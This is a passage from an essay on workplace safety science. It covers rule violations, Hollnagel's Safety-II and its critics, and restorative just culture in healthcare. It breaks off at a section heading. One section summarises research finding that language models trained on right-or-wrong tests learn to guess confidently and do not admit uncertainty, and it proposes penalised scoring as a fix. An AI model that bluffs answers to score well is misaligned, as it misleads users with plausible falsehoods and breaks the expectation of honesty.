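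Bad rules are common enough to worry about. Reason writes that nearly 70 per cent of human performance problems in the nuclear industry came from bad procedures, but his broad definition includes procedures that nobody could find or that had never been written. Hudson and colleagues make the narrower claim that most procedural problems in American nuclear plants arose because people followed incorrect instructions. In their example, a worker testing a valve that should stay open follows the instruction to "open and close the valve" and leaves it shut.

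### Breaking rules for fun or convenience

A shunter with a coupling that is too short is an easy case for the new view. An officer who steers close to another ship because he is bored and wants to show off is a much harder one, and Reason says such behaviour has contributed to several collisions. Dekker bases his account of local rationality on the idea that people "do not come to work to do a bad job", and adds that what they do must make sense to them, or they would not do it. The officer's behaviour does make sense to him, but so does almost anything people do on purpose. He may also want to do a good job, since someone can want that and still enjoy taking a risk.

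An investigator can ask why his action made sense to him without excusing it. A truthful answer would be that the watch was dull, he trusted his own skill and he wanted to impress somebody. That shows his self-interest more clearly than a finding only that he broke the rule on safe distances. The question becomes an excuse when the investigator assumes the answer must be some pressure from the job and stops looking after finding one. Most workplaces are short of time, staff or money, so an investigator can nearly always find such a pressure.

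Dekker checks such explanations with the substitution test, which considers whether similar people in the same situation would find the action sensible. If they would not, he says, the cause may be sabotage or a psychiatric disorder, both of which are rare. Neither result fits the officer well. Colleagues who enjoy the same game would find his behaviour sensible, so he would pass. Stricter colleagues might find it senseless, but he is neither a saboteur nor ill. The test is useful because it can show that a practice is common, but a whole crew can share a bad habit for selfish reasons.

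Defenders of the new view can fairly reply that working conditions contribute to violations committed out of boredom. Hudson and colleagues say that optimizing violations are more common where people spend long periods on monotonous work, or where rules are too restrictive or seem out of date. A shipping company might prevent more close passes by making the watch less tedious than by punishing one officer. Violations committed for convenience can also point to a fault in design. Reason compares routine violations to the muddy tracks people make across a park when the paved paths don't take them where they want to go, and a sensible park-keeper might pave the tracks. But walking across the grass endangers nobody, whereas the officer puts two crews at risk for his own entertainment, without anyone else's agreement.

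Such cases may be fairly rare. Hudson and colleagues say violations usually come from well-intentioned staff trying to get the job done, and Catchpole (2013), in *Toward the modelling of safety violations in healthcare systems*, says the same of health care. The main evidence from offshore work is a study of 182 operators and supervisors in the North Sea. Four factors predicted 64 per cent of the variance in rule-breaking: expecting to have to bend the rules, feeling skilled enough to do without them, seeing opportunities for shortcuts, and poor planning. A rival model, based on the assumption that people break rules unless supervisors catch and punish them, predicted only 20 per cent.

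These figures are impressive, but they don't show that the motives were good. Someone who sees a chance to take a shortcut may want to help the company or to finish early. Feeling too skilled to need the procedure is an attitude of the worker, even if experience on the job encourages it. Expecting to break rules is so close to breaking them that it predicts the behaviour without explaining much. The study also doesn't show that punishment has no effect. Hudson and colleagues explain that supervision and the threat of punishment predicted little because the Shell companies involved had already dealt with those problems, so doing more would not have helped much.

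Their results from a separate offshore study give the new view better support. They call people who dislike breaking rules "sheep" and people who do not much mind it "wolves". Wolves made up 63.4 per cent of respondents. Calculating from the sizes of the paper's four groups, about 47 per cent of the wolves had recently broken rules, but so had about 38 per cent of the sheep. Disliking violations evidently did not stop people from committing them, which suggests that circumstances mattered a good deal. However, the published percentages would fit a sample of only 71 people, and in a sample that small the difference between wolves and sheep could easily be due to chance.

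Parker, Reason and others surveyed 1,656 drivers and found that those who reported more deliberate violations had more accidents, after allowing for age, sex and exposure, while those who reported more errors or lapses did not. Reason says the people most likely to break rules are young men who rate their own skills highly and care less than others about what people think of them. He still prefers to study attitudes, group norms and situations, because managers can change those and can't change anyone's age. That is a practical reason for studying the system, but it is not evidence that the system caused the behaviour.

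A manager could test whether people break a rule to get the work done by removing the obstacle and seeing whether they stop. If British Rail had fitted longer couplings in one yard, shunters who went between moving wagons only out of necessity should have stopped doing so. Some might have continued out of habit, so the clearest evidence would come from new recruits who had never worked with the short couplings. If they also learned to go between moving wagons, convenience or bravado would be a better explanation than necessity.

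The timing of violations also helps show why people commit them. Violations meant to get the work done should increase when people are busy, while those meant to relieve boredom should increase when little is happening. *Defining the methodological challenges and opportunities for an effective science* describes a survey at two well-regarded children's hospitals, where staff reported that they were more likely to violate medication procedures in emergencies than in routine work. This fits the first pattern, although violations committed in an emergency are also the easiest to admit.

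Secrecy is harder to interpret. Dekker argues that the threat of punishment drives necessary workarounds underground, so a worker who hides a shortcut from managers may be hiding nothing worse than a black book. Hiding it from colleagues who do the same job is more suspicious, since they would know whether the job required it. The precautions the worker kept can also help explain the shortcut. A shunter who has to stand between wagons has good reason to agree a signal with the driver first, while one who stands there to impress his friends may not bother.

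## The claim that success and failure have the same causes

Most of the shortcuts people take at work do no harm, and Erik Hollnagel thinks the harmless and harmful ones have the same origin. His efficiency-thoroughness trade-off is the principle that people constantly give up some thoroughness for speed, or the reverse, because they cannot have both in full. Checking the equipment before a job, for example, leaves less time to do it. People favour thoroughness when safety or quality matters most and efficiency when output does, but a job needs at least a little of each to succeed. In *The ETTO Principle* (2009), Hollnagel rejects the assumption that failures and successes have different origins and that studying them together is of little use.

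He later widened the idea into a programme for managing safety. EUROCONTROL's *From Safety-I to Safety-II*, a white paper he wrote with colleagues for European air traffic control, defines Safety-I as a condition in which as few things as possible go wrong and Safety-II as one in which as many things as possible go right. The case for Safety-II starts from the gap between work as imagined and work as done, which people close by adjusting what they do to the conditions. Because they are short of time and information, their adjustments are approximate. These are nearly always good enough, but occasionally several of them combine in a way nobody expected and something goes wrong.

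Hollnagel and his co-authors conclude that investigators should find out how a job usually goes right before asking why it went wrong this time. They also warn managers against trying to make work safer by restricting how people adjust it, because the restrictions would prevent successes too. Airlines flew 37.5 million flights in 2012 and had 75 accidents, or one per 500,000 flights, so a safety department that studies only accidents ignores almost everything pilots and controllers do.

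### Mach on knowledge and error

Resilience engineering, the school Hollnagel helped to found, traces this idea to the physicist and philosopher Ernst Mach. In *Knowledge and Error* (1905), Mach wrote that knowledge and error come from the same mental sources and that only success can distinguish them. Resilience engineers paraphrase him as saying that success and failure have the same origins and that only the outcome can distinguish them.

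Mach's remark is about how people find out that they were wrong. The English edition, Mach and Hiebert's *Knowledge and Error* (1976), includes the story of a man who loses his axe and thinks his neighbour's son moves and behaves like a thief. Then he happens to dig up the axe in a ravine, and the next day the boy no longer looks like a thief. The man judged the boy by his manner both times, and only finding the axe showed him which judgment was right, although the boy had been innocent all along. Lenin quoted Mach's remark about success in an attack on Mach's philosophy, and accused him of keeping practice out of the theory of knowledge. Lenin thought that practice distinguishes illusion from reality, which also makes success a test of something that was already true or false.

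### A check that almost never finds anything

Suppose a hospital pharmacist prepares 40 infusion bags a shift and has to spend three minutes checking each one, and the check catches one fault in every 2,000 bags. She spends two hours a shift on checks and finds a fault about once in 50 shifts, or once per 100 hours of checking. If she skips the check, 1,999 bags in 2,000 are fine anyway, and she has two more hours for other work. Her managers call her efficient until a faulty bag reaches a patient, and then they call her negligent, though she did the same thing that day as on every other. Outcome bias probably explains much of the change in their judgment.

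It doesn't follow that her managers had nothing to judge beforehand. Skipping the check saves three minutes and carries a 1 in 2,000 chance of missing a fault, so the check is worth making if:

(1/2,000) × cost of a missed fault > 3 minutes

That works out at more than 100 hours of a pharmacist's time. If a missed fault only means that somebody has to prepare the bag again, the pharmacist is right to skip the check and the rule is wasteful. If a missed fault would probably kill a patient, the check is well worth the time, and skipping it was a bad decision even on the days when nothing happened.

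She may also know that some bags are riskier than others. Suppose a tenth of them contain complicated mixtures, with a fault in 1 bag in 250, while the rest have a fault in only 1 in 9,000. The overall rate is still 1 in 2,000. Checking only the mixtures would take her 12 minutes a shift and catch four out of five faults, with 12.5 hours of checking for each fault found. Checking the ordinary bags would take 450 hours for each fault found. A pharmacist who skips the ordinary bags and one who skips the mixtures will both get a good result almost every time, but the second takes 36 times the risk with each bag she skips.

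### Same process, same causes or no difference

The claim that success and failure have the same origin can mean that the same kind of process produces both. On the day the faulty bag gets through, the pharmacist makes her usual sort of adjustment. The evidence on routine violations supports this reading well, because people mostly depart from procedures without harm. The reading is also useful, since an investigator who looks only for something unusual in the pharmacist's behaviour that day won't find it.

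The claim that success and failure have the same *causes* is bolder. Unless the result was pure chance, something must have differed between the bag that caused harm and the others, and here the difference was the fault. Hollnagel seems to accept this. *Failures and ETTO* (Vinson, 2006), a blog post about Hollnagel's work, reports his view that people sometimes fail because context and conditions vary. In that case, the unusual conditions help to cause the failure and were absent when things went well.

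The skipped check also contributes differently to the two results. If the pharmacist had done the check, she would have prevented the harm, but the other 1,999 patients would still have been fine. Skipping checks saved her time but didn't make anyone's infusion safe. Other adjustments fit Hollnagel's claim better. When a railway shunter steps between moving wagons because the coupling is short, the same act that lets him join the train may kill him.

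The most radical reading is that nothing distinguishes success from failure before the outcome. This is true of many single cases. The pharmacist can't tell which ordinary bag has the fault, which is why she needs a check. But she can tell whether a bag holds a complicated mixture and whether it has been checked, and both affect the risk.

Only this radical reading would erase the line between acceptable and unacceptable conduct. Drunk driving shows why the other two would not. A drunk driver who gets home safely may have had the same blood alcohol level, and steered the same way, as one who hits a cyclist. The police can arrest either of them because drunk drivers crash more often than sober ones. If drinking did not affect the risk, there would be no reason to forbid driving drunk.

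Hollnagel can't consistently hold the radical reading either. EUROCONTROL's white paper recommends acting before something happens and using risk assessments to identify the conditions in which people's adjustments become hard to control. Nobody could identify those conditions in advance if they looked the same as safe ones until the accident.

### Leveson on how engineers already work

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks the practice that Safety-II is meant to replace never existed. In *Safety-III*, she points out that hospitals sterilize their instruments without waiting for an outbreak of infection. For at least a century, she writes, engineers have tried to identify hazards, the system states that can lead to a loss, and to design them out. They also investigate accidents, but that is a small part of their work. They don't regard people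 mainly as a liability, since they keep pilots in cockpits to deal with events no designer foresaw. Haavik (2021), who takes a more neutral position, gives this complaint some support in *Debates and politics in safety science*. He notes that Hollnagel constructed the term Safety-I and that hardly anyone outside the Safety-II community uses it.

Leveson also finds "going right" too vague to define safety. A chemical plant that meets its daily quota has done something right, but it may also be polluting a river, and the quotas and the pollution can rise together. If "going right" only means avoiding an accident, then asking what did not go right is the same as asking what went wrong. Haavik records a similar criticism that Safety-II turns back into Safety-I once somebody defines the limits of success.

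She is less fair to Hollnagel's statement that things happen in the same way whatever the outcome. She replies that forgetting to turn off a tap can flood her kitchen but won't give her car a flat tyre. Hollnagel meant that the habit of leaving a tap running while doing something else is usually harmless but occasionally causes a flood, not that any cause can have any effect.

Her warning about learning from success is much stronger. A run of harmless shortcuts can make people overconfident, as the shuttle's clean record did before Challenger, and they may then take larger risks. Hospitals used the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, hundreds of times before a design flaw and a change in how operators worked led to a massive overdose. The pharmacist would learn just as little from a few weeks without a complaint.

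Defenders can answer that studying ordinary work means watching how people do it, not counting uneventful days. Someone who watched the pharmacist for a single shift would see that she never made the check, and could ask why before anyone was harmed. Leveson says investigators already know how things usually go right, because people trained the pilots and designed the brakes. That may be true of brakes, but investigators often don't know how staff do their jobs.

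One of Leveson's own cases supports the defenders' claim. A nurse did not give a patient a drug before surgery. She had never given it in similar cases, and the omission had always been harmless, but this was a new type of operation that required the drug. Nobody had told her, the doctor was confused about who was responsible, and everyone assumed that someone else was giving it. As Hollnagel would expect, a safe omission became harmful when the conditions changed, and an investigator needs to know the normal routine to understand it. But the case also counts against the idea that only the outcome could have revealed the danger. Whoever introduced the operation could have known that it required the drug, and the hospital investigated with Leveson's methods only after the third occurrence.

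Leveson's best examples against Safety-II are about restrictions on what people can do. The white paper states that constraining people's adjustments will "inevitably" reduce their ability to get good results. Leveson replies that hospitals can buy tubes for medication, oxygen and nutrition whose connectors do not fit one another. A nurse then cannot make the wrong connection, and can still do everything she would want to do. Such a design might have saved Julie Thao's patient, because the epidural and penicillin bags fitted the same tubing. Universal connectors are cheaper and more efficient, so there is a trade-off, but the hospital makes it when it buys equipment, and the nurse does not have to give up speed. Locked cockpit doors are a harder case. They keep attackers out, but in the Germanwings crash the co-pilot used one to shut out the captain before flying into a mountain. Leveson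 still thinks the lock is right, because attackers are the more likely danger.

Hollnagel and his co-authors reply moderately to much of this. They call Safety-I and Safety-II complementary, accept that some accidents result from malfunctions, and expect most existing methods to remain in use. They also say that familiar methods are adequate for most adverse events. That answers the charge that they want to abandon hazard analysis, but it leaves a much smaller disagreement than is implied by the claim that safety management needs a new paradigm.

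### Cooper on the evidence

Safety-II could prevent injuries even if its theory is weak. Cooper (2020), in *The Emperor has no clothes*, reviewed it together with two related programmes, Dekker's Safety Differently and Human and Organizational Performance. He reported that no peer-reviewed study showed whether their propositions were valid or whether applying them reduced incidents or injuries. He also found only one new method, Hollnagel's functional resonance analysis, which maps how variations in different parts of a job may combine. Otherwise, he says, advocates rely on the techniques they criticize, so if injuries fell, nobody would know whether the new ideas or the old techniques were the cause.

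Cooper's indirect evidence is weaker. Australian construction companies have used "positive performance indicators" since 1994 to measure what they do to manage safety, and reliable links between those measures and safety outcomes are rare. This is a reason for caution about replacing injury counts with counts of good things. But the indicators measured what management did, whereas Hollnagel wants to study how workers adjust to their conditions, so they don't directly test his proposal.

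Cooper also compares two ways of running deep-sea fishing. Skippers who decide alone keep fishing in more and more dangerous conditions, while formal safety structures roughly halve the rate of fatal incidents. He calls this the clearest view yet of the two philosophies in action. A defender could fairly object that the white paper tells organizations to stay alert to the possibility of failure, which these skippers don't do. The comparison is better evidence against the radical reading of Hollnagel's claim, because formal rules about when to fish could not have saved anyone if nothing distinguished success from failure in advance.

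He also argues that a high success rate can hide many deaths. If only 99.9 per cent of America's 125 million workers had survived their jobs in 2019, 125,000 would have died instead of 5,333. The white paper does not suggest settling for 99.9 per cent, so this does not refute it. But the argument points to a real difficulty with measuring safety by successes, which the white paper recommends doing to show that safety work has had an effect. If airline accidents had doubled in 2012 from 75 to 150, the share of flights without an accident would have fallen from 99.9998 to 99.9996 per cent. The success rate gives no information beyond the number of flights and the number of accidents, and it makes the change harder to see.

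Hollnagel does not count Safety-II as part of the "new view", as Cooper acknowledges, so he need not defend Dekker's call for "safety anarchists", which Cooper attacks at length in the review. Cooper also has a stake in the argument, because he recommends, and has published on, a rival method in which workers observe and score each other's safe behaviour. But his complaint about missing trials does not depend on that stake, and a defender could refute it by producing a trial.

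The existing evidence supports only earlier steps in the argument. In the construction-site experiment by Heraghty, Dekker and Rae, readers who saw several people's accounts of an accident proposed fewer remedies aimed at individuals. The experiment did not measure whether their proposals would have prevented injuries. A direct test would assign some hospital wards to study their everyday work and others to continue as before, then compare the harm to patients. Leveson's alternative would benefit from the same test. She credits engineering methods with the fall in aviation accidents, but aviation also changed its training, equipment and regulation. She describes the first attempts to use her newer methods in health care only as very promising.

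### Hopkins on misread models

Leveson accuses Hollnagel of misrepresenting other people's work, and Andrew Hopkins, a sociologist who studies major accidents, accuses her of the same. His paper *Leveson and Dekker on Reason* (2023) defends James Reason's Swiss cheese model, in which an organization's defences are like slices of cheese with holes in them, and an accident happens only when the holes line up. Leveson called this a reinvention of the domino model of the 1930s, in which each event causes the next. Hopkins replies that in Reason's model one failed defence does not make the next one fail, and that the next defence normally works and prevents the accident.

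His argument depends on two meanings of "cause". A sufficient cause guarantees its effect, as the fall of the first domino guarantees the fall of the last if nothing interferes. A necessary cause is one without which the event would not have happened. Each hole in the cheese is necessary for the accident but not sufficient. The same is true of the pharmacist's skipped check, so it can occur 1,999 times without harm and still help to explain the one failure. Reason's model therefore allows for much of what Hollnagel says about ordinary conduct leading to rare disasters.

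Hopkins uses the same distinction against Dekker's argument that looking back from an accident is of doubtful value because the past does not completely determine the future. Hopkins answers that an investigator only needs to find something that would have prevented the accident and that somebody has the power to change, which doesn't require predicting the future. He also rejects Dekker's use of Newton's third law to suggest that traditional investigators expect a large effect to have an equally large cause. Newton's physics allows small actions to have large effects, as when a finger pulling a trigger kills someone.

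Hopkins is persuasive about what Reason wrote, but he concedes in a footnote that real defences often depend on one another and that the failure of one sometimes causes the rest to fail. Leveson is right to worry about such interactions, even if she was wrong to read Reason's model as a domino model. Hopkins also calls hindsight a virtue when the purpose is prevention and a source of bias when the purpose is blame, but it can also mislead people who are looking for hazards. His essay defends Reason and doesn't examine Safety-II, so it undermines the caricature of older methods but doesn't show whether Hollnagel's methods would work better.

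### Right and wrong answers from a language model

In AI systems that generate text, the same process clearly produces both successes and failures. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Adam Kalai and colleagues, attributes these systems' plausible falsehoods, which researchers call hallucinations, partly to the way the systems are tested. Most tests give a point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A system with a 10 per cent chance of guessing somebody's birthday correctly would therefore average 0.1 points by guessing and none by admitting ignorance. Developers who train systems to do well on these tests end up with systems that guess, and this guessing produces some right answers as well as wrong ones.

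The radical reading fails here too. A system may have no way to tell a lucky birthday from an unlucky one, but a question on which it has a 10 per cent chance still differs from one on which it has a 95 per cent chance. Kalai and colleagues propose that tests should state a confidence threshold and penalize wrong answers to match. With a threshold of 90 per cent, a wrong answer would lose nine points. A guess with a 60 per cent chance of being right would then lose three points on average:

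0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 9 = −3

An answer with a 95 per cent chance of being correct would gain half a point on average. Under this rule, making the 60 per cent guess is a bad decision even when the guess turns out to be correct. The rule works only as well as the system can estimate its chance of being correct, which developers can check by comparing its stated confidence with how often it is right.

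## Restorative just culture and its critics

An organization that has worked out why an infusion went wrong still has to decide what to do about the people involved. Many just-culture policies rely on retributive accountability, in which the organization determines who broke which rule and what penalty they deserve. Dekker prefers restorative accountability, and his checklist (Dekker, 2024) gives its three questions: who is hurt, what do they need, and whose obligation is it to meet that need?

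For the death at St. Mary's Hospital, the retributive questions concern the unscanned bag, Julie Thao, and her suspension and probation. The restorative questions begin with the patient's son and family, who might have needed an explanation, an apology and money. They also concern Thao's needs, because safety writers regard a practitioner who feels responsible for harming a patient as a "second victim". Thao would have owed the family something, as would the managers who let her work such long hours and whoever chose bags that fitted the same tubing.

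### A restorative process from start to finish

New Zealand's Ministry of Health commissioned a restorative response for people injured by surgical mesh, a netting that surgeons implant to support weakened tissue. Wailling, Kooijman and colleagues (2022), in *Humanizing harm*, describe how it worked:

1. Facilitators prepare the participants separately. They find out who needs to attend and how each person wants to tell their story. Everyone, including the facilitator, has to agree to go ahead, and they settle in advance what they may repeat outside the room.
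2. Patients, families, clinicians and the organizations responsible meet face to face. In larger groups they often sit in a circle and answer the facilitator's questions in turn, so that a surgeon gets no more time than a patient.
3. They discuss what happened, how it affected each of them, and who is responsible for putting it right. The responsible parties listen and then repeat the main points back.
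4. The group agrees on actions by consensus and records them in a document that the public can read.
5. All the parties agree on a joint arrangement for overseeing the actions.

The needs that emerged were often practical. Patients needed compensation, counselling, childcare and transport, and clinicians needed leave and counselling. Evaluators concluded that the process could meet the needs of most people involved, and recommended offering it alongside existing regulation.

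In *Restorative just culture significantly improves stakeholder inclusion, second victim experiences*, Turner, Sveticic and colleagues (2022) describe how a mental health service on Australia's Gold Coast adapted the approach to single incidents. The consultant and team leader respond immediately, and staff ask the family for their concerns and recommendations. Reviewers reconstruct the patient's care, including what went well, and check their findings. Managers then help turn the recommendations into actions. Finally, someone explains the report to the family.

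Nearly every recommendation named one post as responsible for carrying it out. Plans to check that it had been carried out accompanied 96 per cent of recommendations, but only 23 per cent included a plan to check whether the change had worked.

### Accountability without blame

The bioethicist Virginia Sharpe supplied much of the theory in 2003 and 2004. Under her forward-looking accountability, people are responsible for making changes that prevent a repetition, such as correcting a poor design or investigating causes, whether or not they deserve blame. Dekker adopted the idea and argues that blame-free does not mean accountability-free. *Restorative Just Culture* (Kaur, de Boer and colleagues, 2019) reports his view that an account is something people tell, share and learn from, rather than something they must settle like a debt.

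Dekker is right that people can be held accountable without being blamed. A hospital can make a purchasing manager accountable for replacing the interchangeable tubing by June without blaming her for the tubing it already has. But if June passes and she has done nothing, the hospital has to find out why before it can respond sensibly. She may have had no budget, or she may not have bothered. Forward-looking accountability therefore needs some judgment of past conduct as soon as a deadline passes.

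### What punishment does to reporting

Much of the practical case against retribution depends on the claim that people hide their errors when they fear punishment. Dekker cites a 50 per cent fall in incident reports by Dutch air traffic controllers after prosecutors had charged some of their colleagues. The number of reports depends on two things:

reports = incidents × share of incidents reported

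If 200 incidents happen in a year and controllers report 100 of them, a later fall to 50 reports could mean that they now report a quarter of incidents instead of half. It could also mean that only 100 incidents happened and they still reported half, but one prosecution is unlikely to have made the airspace twice as safe. Dekker's explanation, that controllers report a smaller share of incidents, is much more plausible.

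The figure does not show which reports disappeared. Losing 50 reports of trivial events would matter much less than losing 50 of near-collisions, although controllers presumably have most reason to hide the serious ones. We also cannot infer much from a criminal prosecution about the effect of a written warning from a manager.

### Mersey Care and the Gold Coast

The best-known trial of restorative practice at work took place at Mersey Care, a National Health Service (NHS) trust in the Liverpool region with about 8,000 staff. In 2014 it had an unusually high number of disciplinary cases. Over 18 months it replaced investigations of supposed offenders with conversations among everyone involved, removed judgmental language from its policies, and stopped suspending staff unless there was evidence of a threat.

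Kaur and colleagues compared the trust before and after these changes. Disciplinary and suspension cases in two units fell from 66 to 37. Requests for face-to-face counselling rose from an average of 283 a year to 378, which they treat as a sign that staff felt freer to seek help. Reports of adverse events rose by between 7 and 18 per cent a year from 2014 to 2017. Kaur and colleagues assume that the number of events stayed about the same, and infer that staff became more open about reporting them. Dekker makes the same inference about the Dutch controllers, but it is weaker here because the rise includes years before the programme.

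The financial results are harder to accept. After corrections for inflation and acquisitions, the trust's salary bill was £157 million in each of the two years before the change, £143 million in the first year after it and £154 million in the second. Kaur and colleagues put the saving at about £4 million a year. The average difference is about £8.5 million, but most of it comes from the first year, and the saving fell to £3 million in the second. They add about £1 million saved in legal and termination costs, then assume that half of the £5 million total is due to the programme. The resulting estimate of £2.5 million is therefore little more than a guess.

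The study had no control group, and a freeze on suspensions would reduce suspensions regardless of its effect on trust or safety. Kaur and colleagues interviewed mostly executives and managers, and acknowledge that hearing directly from front-line staff would have been valuable. They also state that the researchers had no part in introducing the programme, but two of the paper's five authors, Rafferty and Oates, led the trust. The two speak as its chief executive and its workforce director in *Transforming organisational culture principles and practice of restorative just culture*. The researchers interviewed the holders of both posts. Wailling and colleagues, who favour restorative practice, advise caution about the findings and object that the study left out patients and families.

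Turner and colleagues' Gold Coast evaluation is more informative, although Dekker also co-wrote it. They surveyed staff in 2017 and 2019, and audited reviews from the two years before the new process began and the year after.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Staff afraid of disciplinary action | 34.9% | 27.3% |
| Staff who trusted the hospital to handle incidents fairly | 25.3% | 40.3% |
| Recommendations per incident | 1.9 | 3.9 |
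| Recommendations that auditors rated weak | 73.2% | 61.3% |
| Reviewed incidents that were suicides | 87.2% | 42.1% |

Most recommendations were still weak afterwards, meaning that they relied on individuals to follow a policy or heed a warning. Auditors rated only 8 per cent as strong.

The last row of the table makes the rest harder to interpret, because the service began to review many more suicide attempts and near misses, which may be easier to write good recommendations about than deaths by suicide. The study had no control group, and only about half the staff answered each survey. Turner and colleagues did not measure what families thought of the process, and records showed that reviewers had sought the views of patients or carers in only 58 per cent of cases, which is a serious gap for a method that starts with the question of who is hurt.

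Results from elsewhere have similar problems. The Royal College of Nursing's *Breaking the mould restorative culture* reports that an NHS trust in Cornwall had 24 suspensions in its worst year and none in progress in October 2021, after adopting a restorative approach. A comparison with the worst year would probably show an improvement even if the trust had changed nothing. *Just culture in healthcare settings* (McKay, Innes and Hope, 2025) reviewed 23 empirical studies of just culture, restorative or otherwise, a small number for an idea that so many hospitals have adopted. The evidence supports the modest claim that staff feel more fairly treated, but it does not yet show that patients are safer.

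### Conditions for success

Restorative processes sometimes fail even when an organization follows the right steps. Boskeljon-Horst, Steinmetz and Dekker (2024), in *Restorative Just Culture*, examined seven cases (five from the Dutch defence organization, one from a hospital and one from an airline) to find out why. They identified eight conditions and grouped them under three headings: the qualities of leaders, leaders' fear of the press, politicians and courts, and the involvement of the second victim.

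In the most successful case, a military pilot's decisions made his commanding officer doubt him. The officer accepted his explanation, but the pilot's colleagues gossiped about him for months. The officer then cancelled all flights and brought the squadron together, and the pilot apologized for betraying their trust. They forgave him without being asked.

By contrast, a worker who transported dangerous goods told his supervisor six times that a load was not properly packed or labelled, but it went anyway. Inspectors happened to be at the destination, and the worker received fifteen fines of up to €1,500 each. The authorities later withdrew the fines, but nobody in his organization had asked for his side of the story, and he burned out and left the profession.

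Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues present their conditions as a hypothesis that needs testing, and their method can't support a stronger claim. They chose cases they already knew, and two of the three researchers had observed or facilitated what followed the incidents. The worker's case supports retributive justice done properly as much as it supports restoration, because he was innocent and a fair hearing on who had broken the rule would have cleared him and identified his supervisor.

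### Reis-Dennis on what blame is for

Poor evidence would not matter to a critic who thinks restorative practice could succeed and still be unjust. The philosopher Samuel Reis-Dennis comes close to this position. Reis-Dennis (2018), in *What ‘Just Culture’ doesn't understand about just punishment*, confines his argument to clear cases of recklessness and malice. He imagines a doctor who leaves an operation she is supervising at a crucial moment to take a personal call, and a nurse who doesn't wash his hands in certain rooms because he dislikes the smell of the soap. The argument runs roughly like this:

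1. A health care system benefits everyone in it only if everyone accepts rules that restrain them.
2. Someone who knowingly breaks those rules without a good excuse takes an unfair advantage. They also insult their colleagues and patients by implying that the rules are for other people.
3. The wrongdoer then stands above the people they have insulted, and any injury makes the imbalance worse.
4. Only a response that looks back at the wrong and expresses resentful blame can restore everyone's standing as equals.
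5. Forward-looking accountability expresses no such blame, and neither do penalties meant purely to deter. Both leave the victims insulted and treat the wrongdoer as something to manage, like a child, an animal or a machine.
6. A just culture that looks only forward therefore disrespects victims and wrongdoers alike.

The fifth premise explains why Reis-Dennis thinks punishment can be a form of respect. A hospital that treats the reckless doctor as a staffing problem, and quietly moves her to a post where she can do less harm, fails to treat her as someone who could feel guilty, apologize and be forgiven. He does not claim that blame makes hospitals safer, and he thinks the safest system would probably fail to treat people as persons. He leaves open how far medicine should adopt the kind of punishment he describes.

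The second premise is strongest where most people keep the rule. Skipping the scan was routine on Thao's unit, so a nurse who did it gained little unfair advantage over her colleagues. She still exposed her patient to a risk the patient had not agreed to, and that might still be an insult. But it is harder to find contempt in a habit the whole ward shares than in a doctor's decision to take a phone call.

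Reis-Dennis also says his account explains why punishment depends partly on consequences the offender could not fully control, as it did for many of Kneer and Machery's participants. He argues that the injury adds to the imbalance. But if two nurses fail to wash their hands for the same reason and only one patient catches an infection, both nurses have shown the same contempt. The infected patient has a stronger claim to compensation, which the hospital can pay without punishing that patient's nurse more harshly.

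The fourth premise matters most for restorative practice. Reis-Dennis criticizes Sharpe's forward-looking accountability, which Dekker endorses, and the deterrent penalties that other just-culture writers favour. A restorative meeting differs from both because the participants look back at what happened, and whoever caused harm has to listen to the people affected. Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues write of confession, repentance and forgiveness, and the pilot who apologized to his squadron was plainly not treated as a cog to be reassigned. Apology without punishment seems able to restore people's standing at least some of the time.

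Reis-Dennis can reply that a restorative process is voluntary. The doctor who took the call might refuse to attend, or attend and say that she would do it again. Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues recognize that the process can fail if a practitioner is unwilling to take part, and they propose treating the lack of trust behind that unwillingness as another matter for restoration. That may persuade someone who is frightened, but it offers the patient very little if the doctor is simply contemptuous, and in that case Reis-Dennis's objection succeeds.

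### Responsible but not to blame

Parker and Davies (2020) try to keep individual responsibility without the resentment. In *No Blame No Gain*, they argue that a person is responsible for an error if they could have foreseen it and had enough control to avoid it. Both conditions come in degrees, so a senior doctor may be more responsible than a junior one for the same decision. Blaming someone also involves judging that the error reveals a significant flaw in their character or motives. This distinction between responsibility and blame comes from the philosopher Hanna Pickard's work with people who have addictions or personality disorders. Clinicians can hold these patients responsible for what they do while still treating them with compassion.

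In Parker and Davies's example, Dr Jackson is on his third day on a busy, understaffed ward. He prescribes penicillin to a patient without checking whether she is allergic to it, and she is. Parker and Davies hold him responsible because he could easily have checked, but they think the pressure he was under excuses him from blame and punishment. He should still think about his part in the error and how to avoid repeating it, and he might need more training. They would blame him if he had had plenty of time or had known about the allergy.

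They also argue against no-blame policies, which rely on staff to report their own errors. Suppose a nurse doesn't report one. If the hospital holds her responsible for keeping quiet, it is unclear why it can't also hold people responsible for some of the original errors. If it doesn't, it can't insist on reports. A defender could answer that the two failures usually happen in different conditions. Dr Jackson made his error in a rush, but he could report it the next day with time to think. This is a good reason to treat silence more strictly than error, but a defender who gives it concedes that individuals can be responsible for what they do.

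Parker and Davies admit that the difference between responsibility and blame could get lost in daily work, and suggest telling staff explicitly that nobody is blaming them. Mersey Care's experience is discouraging, because before its reforms staff saw suspension as punishment even though the trust intended it as a neutral precaution. Compulsory training after an error could easily seem like punishment too.

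The philosopher Daniel Tigard thinks practitioners should sometimes take the blame themselves. As Parker and Davies summarize him, self-blame produces regret, remorse and guilt, which show patients that a practitioner is committed to doing better and to repairing the relationship. Critics objected that medicine is a "team sport" and gave examples of the harm that self-blame can do. Tigard replied in *Taking one for the team* that they had misunderstood what he was demanding and of whom. Parker and Davies think his argument works better for taking responsibility than for taking the blame, since guilt and shame can also make people hide their errors.

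Thao's case gives some support to both sides. Her statement that everything was her fault may well have meant something to the patient's family, and an apology that began with the staffing rota would have sounded evasive. But not everything was her fault, and the hospital stood to benefit if people believed it was. A practitioner can take responsibility by saying exactly what she did wrong, and leave others to answer for their part.

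van Baarle, Widdershoven and Molewijk (2025), in *Why ‘just culture’ needs philosophy*, argue that restorative practice needs a different picture of people altogether. They draw on care ethics, which starts from people's dependence on one another, and on dialogical hermeneutics, the view that people come to understand events by interpreting them together. On this picture, repair means restoring trust within a relationship, and moral learning happens when those involved compare their experiences. This answers the charge that restorative practice treats staff as parts of a machine, because nobody asks a machine what an event meant to it. It is less helpful with the doctor who took the call. The process they describe requires openness and mutual trust, which are what a contemptuous or malicious act destroys.

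### Whether a culpability line remains

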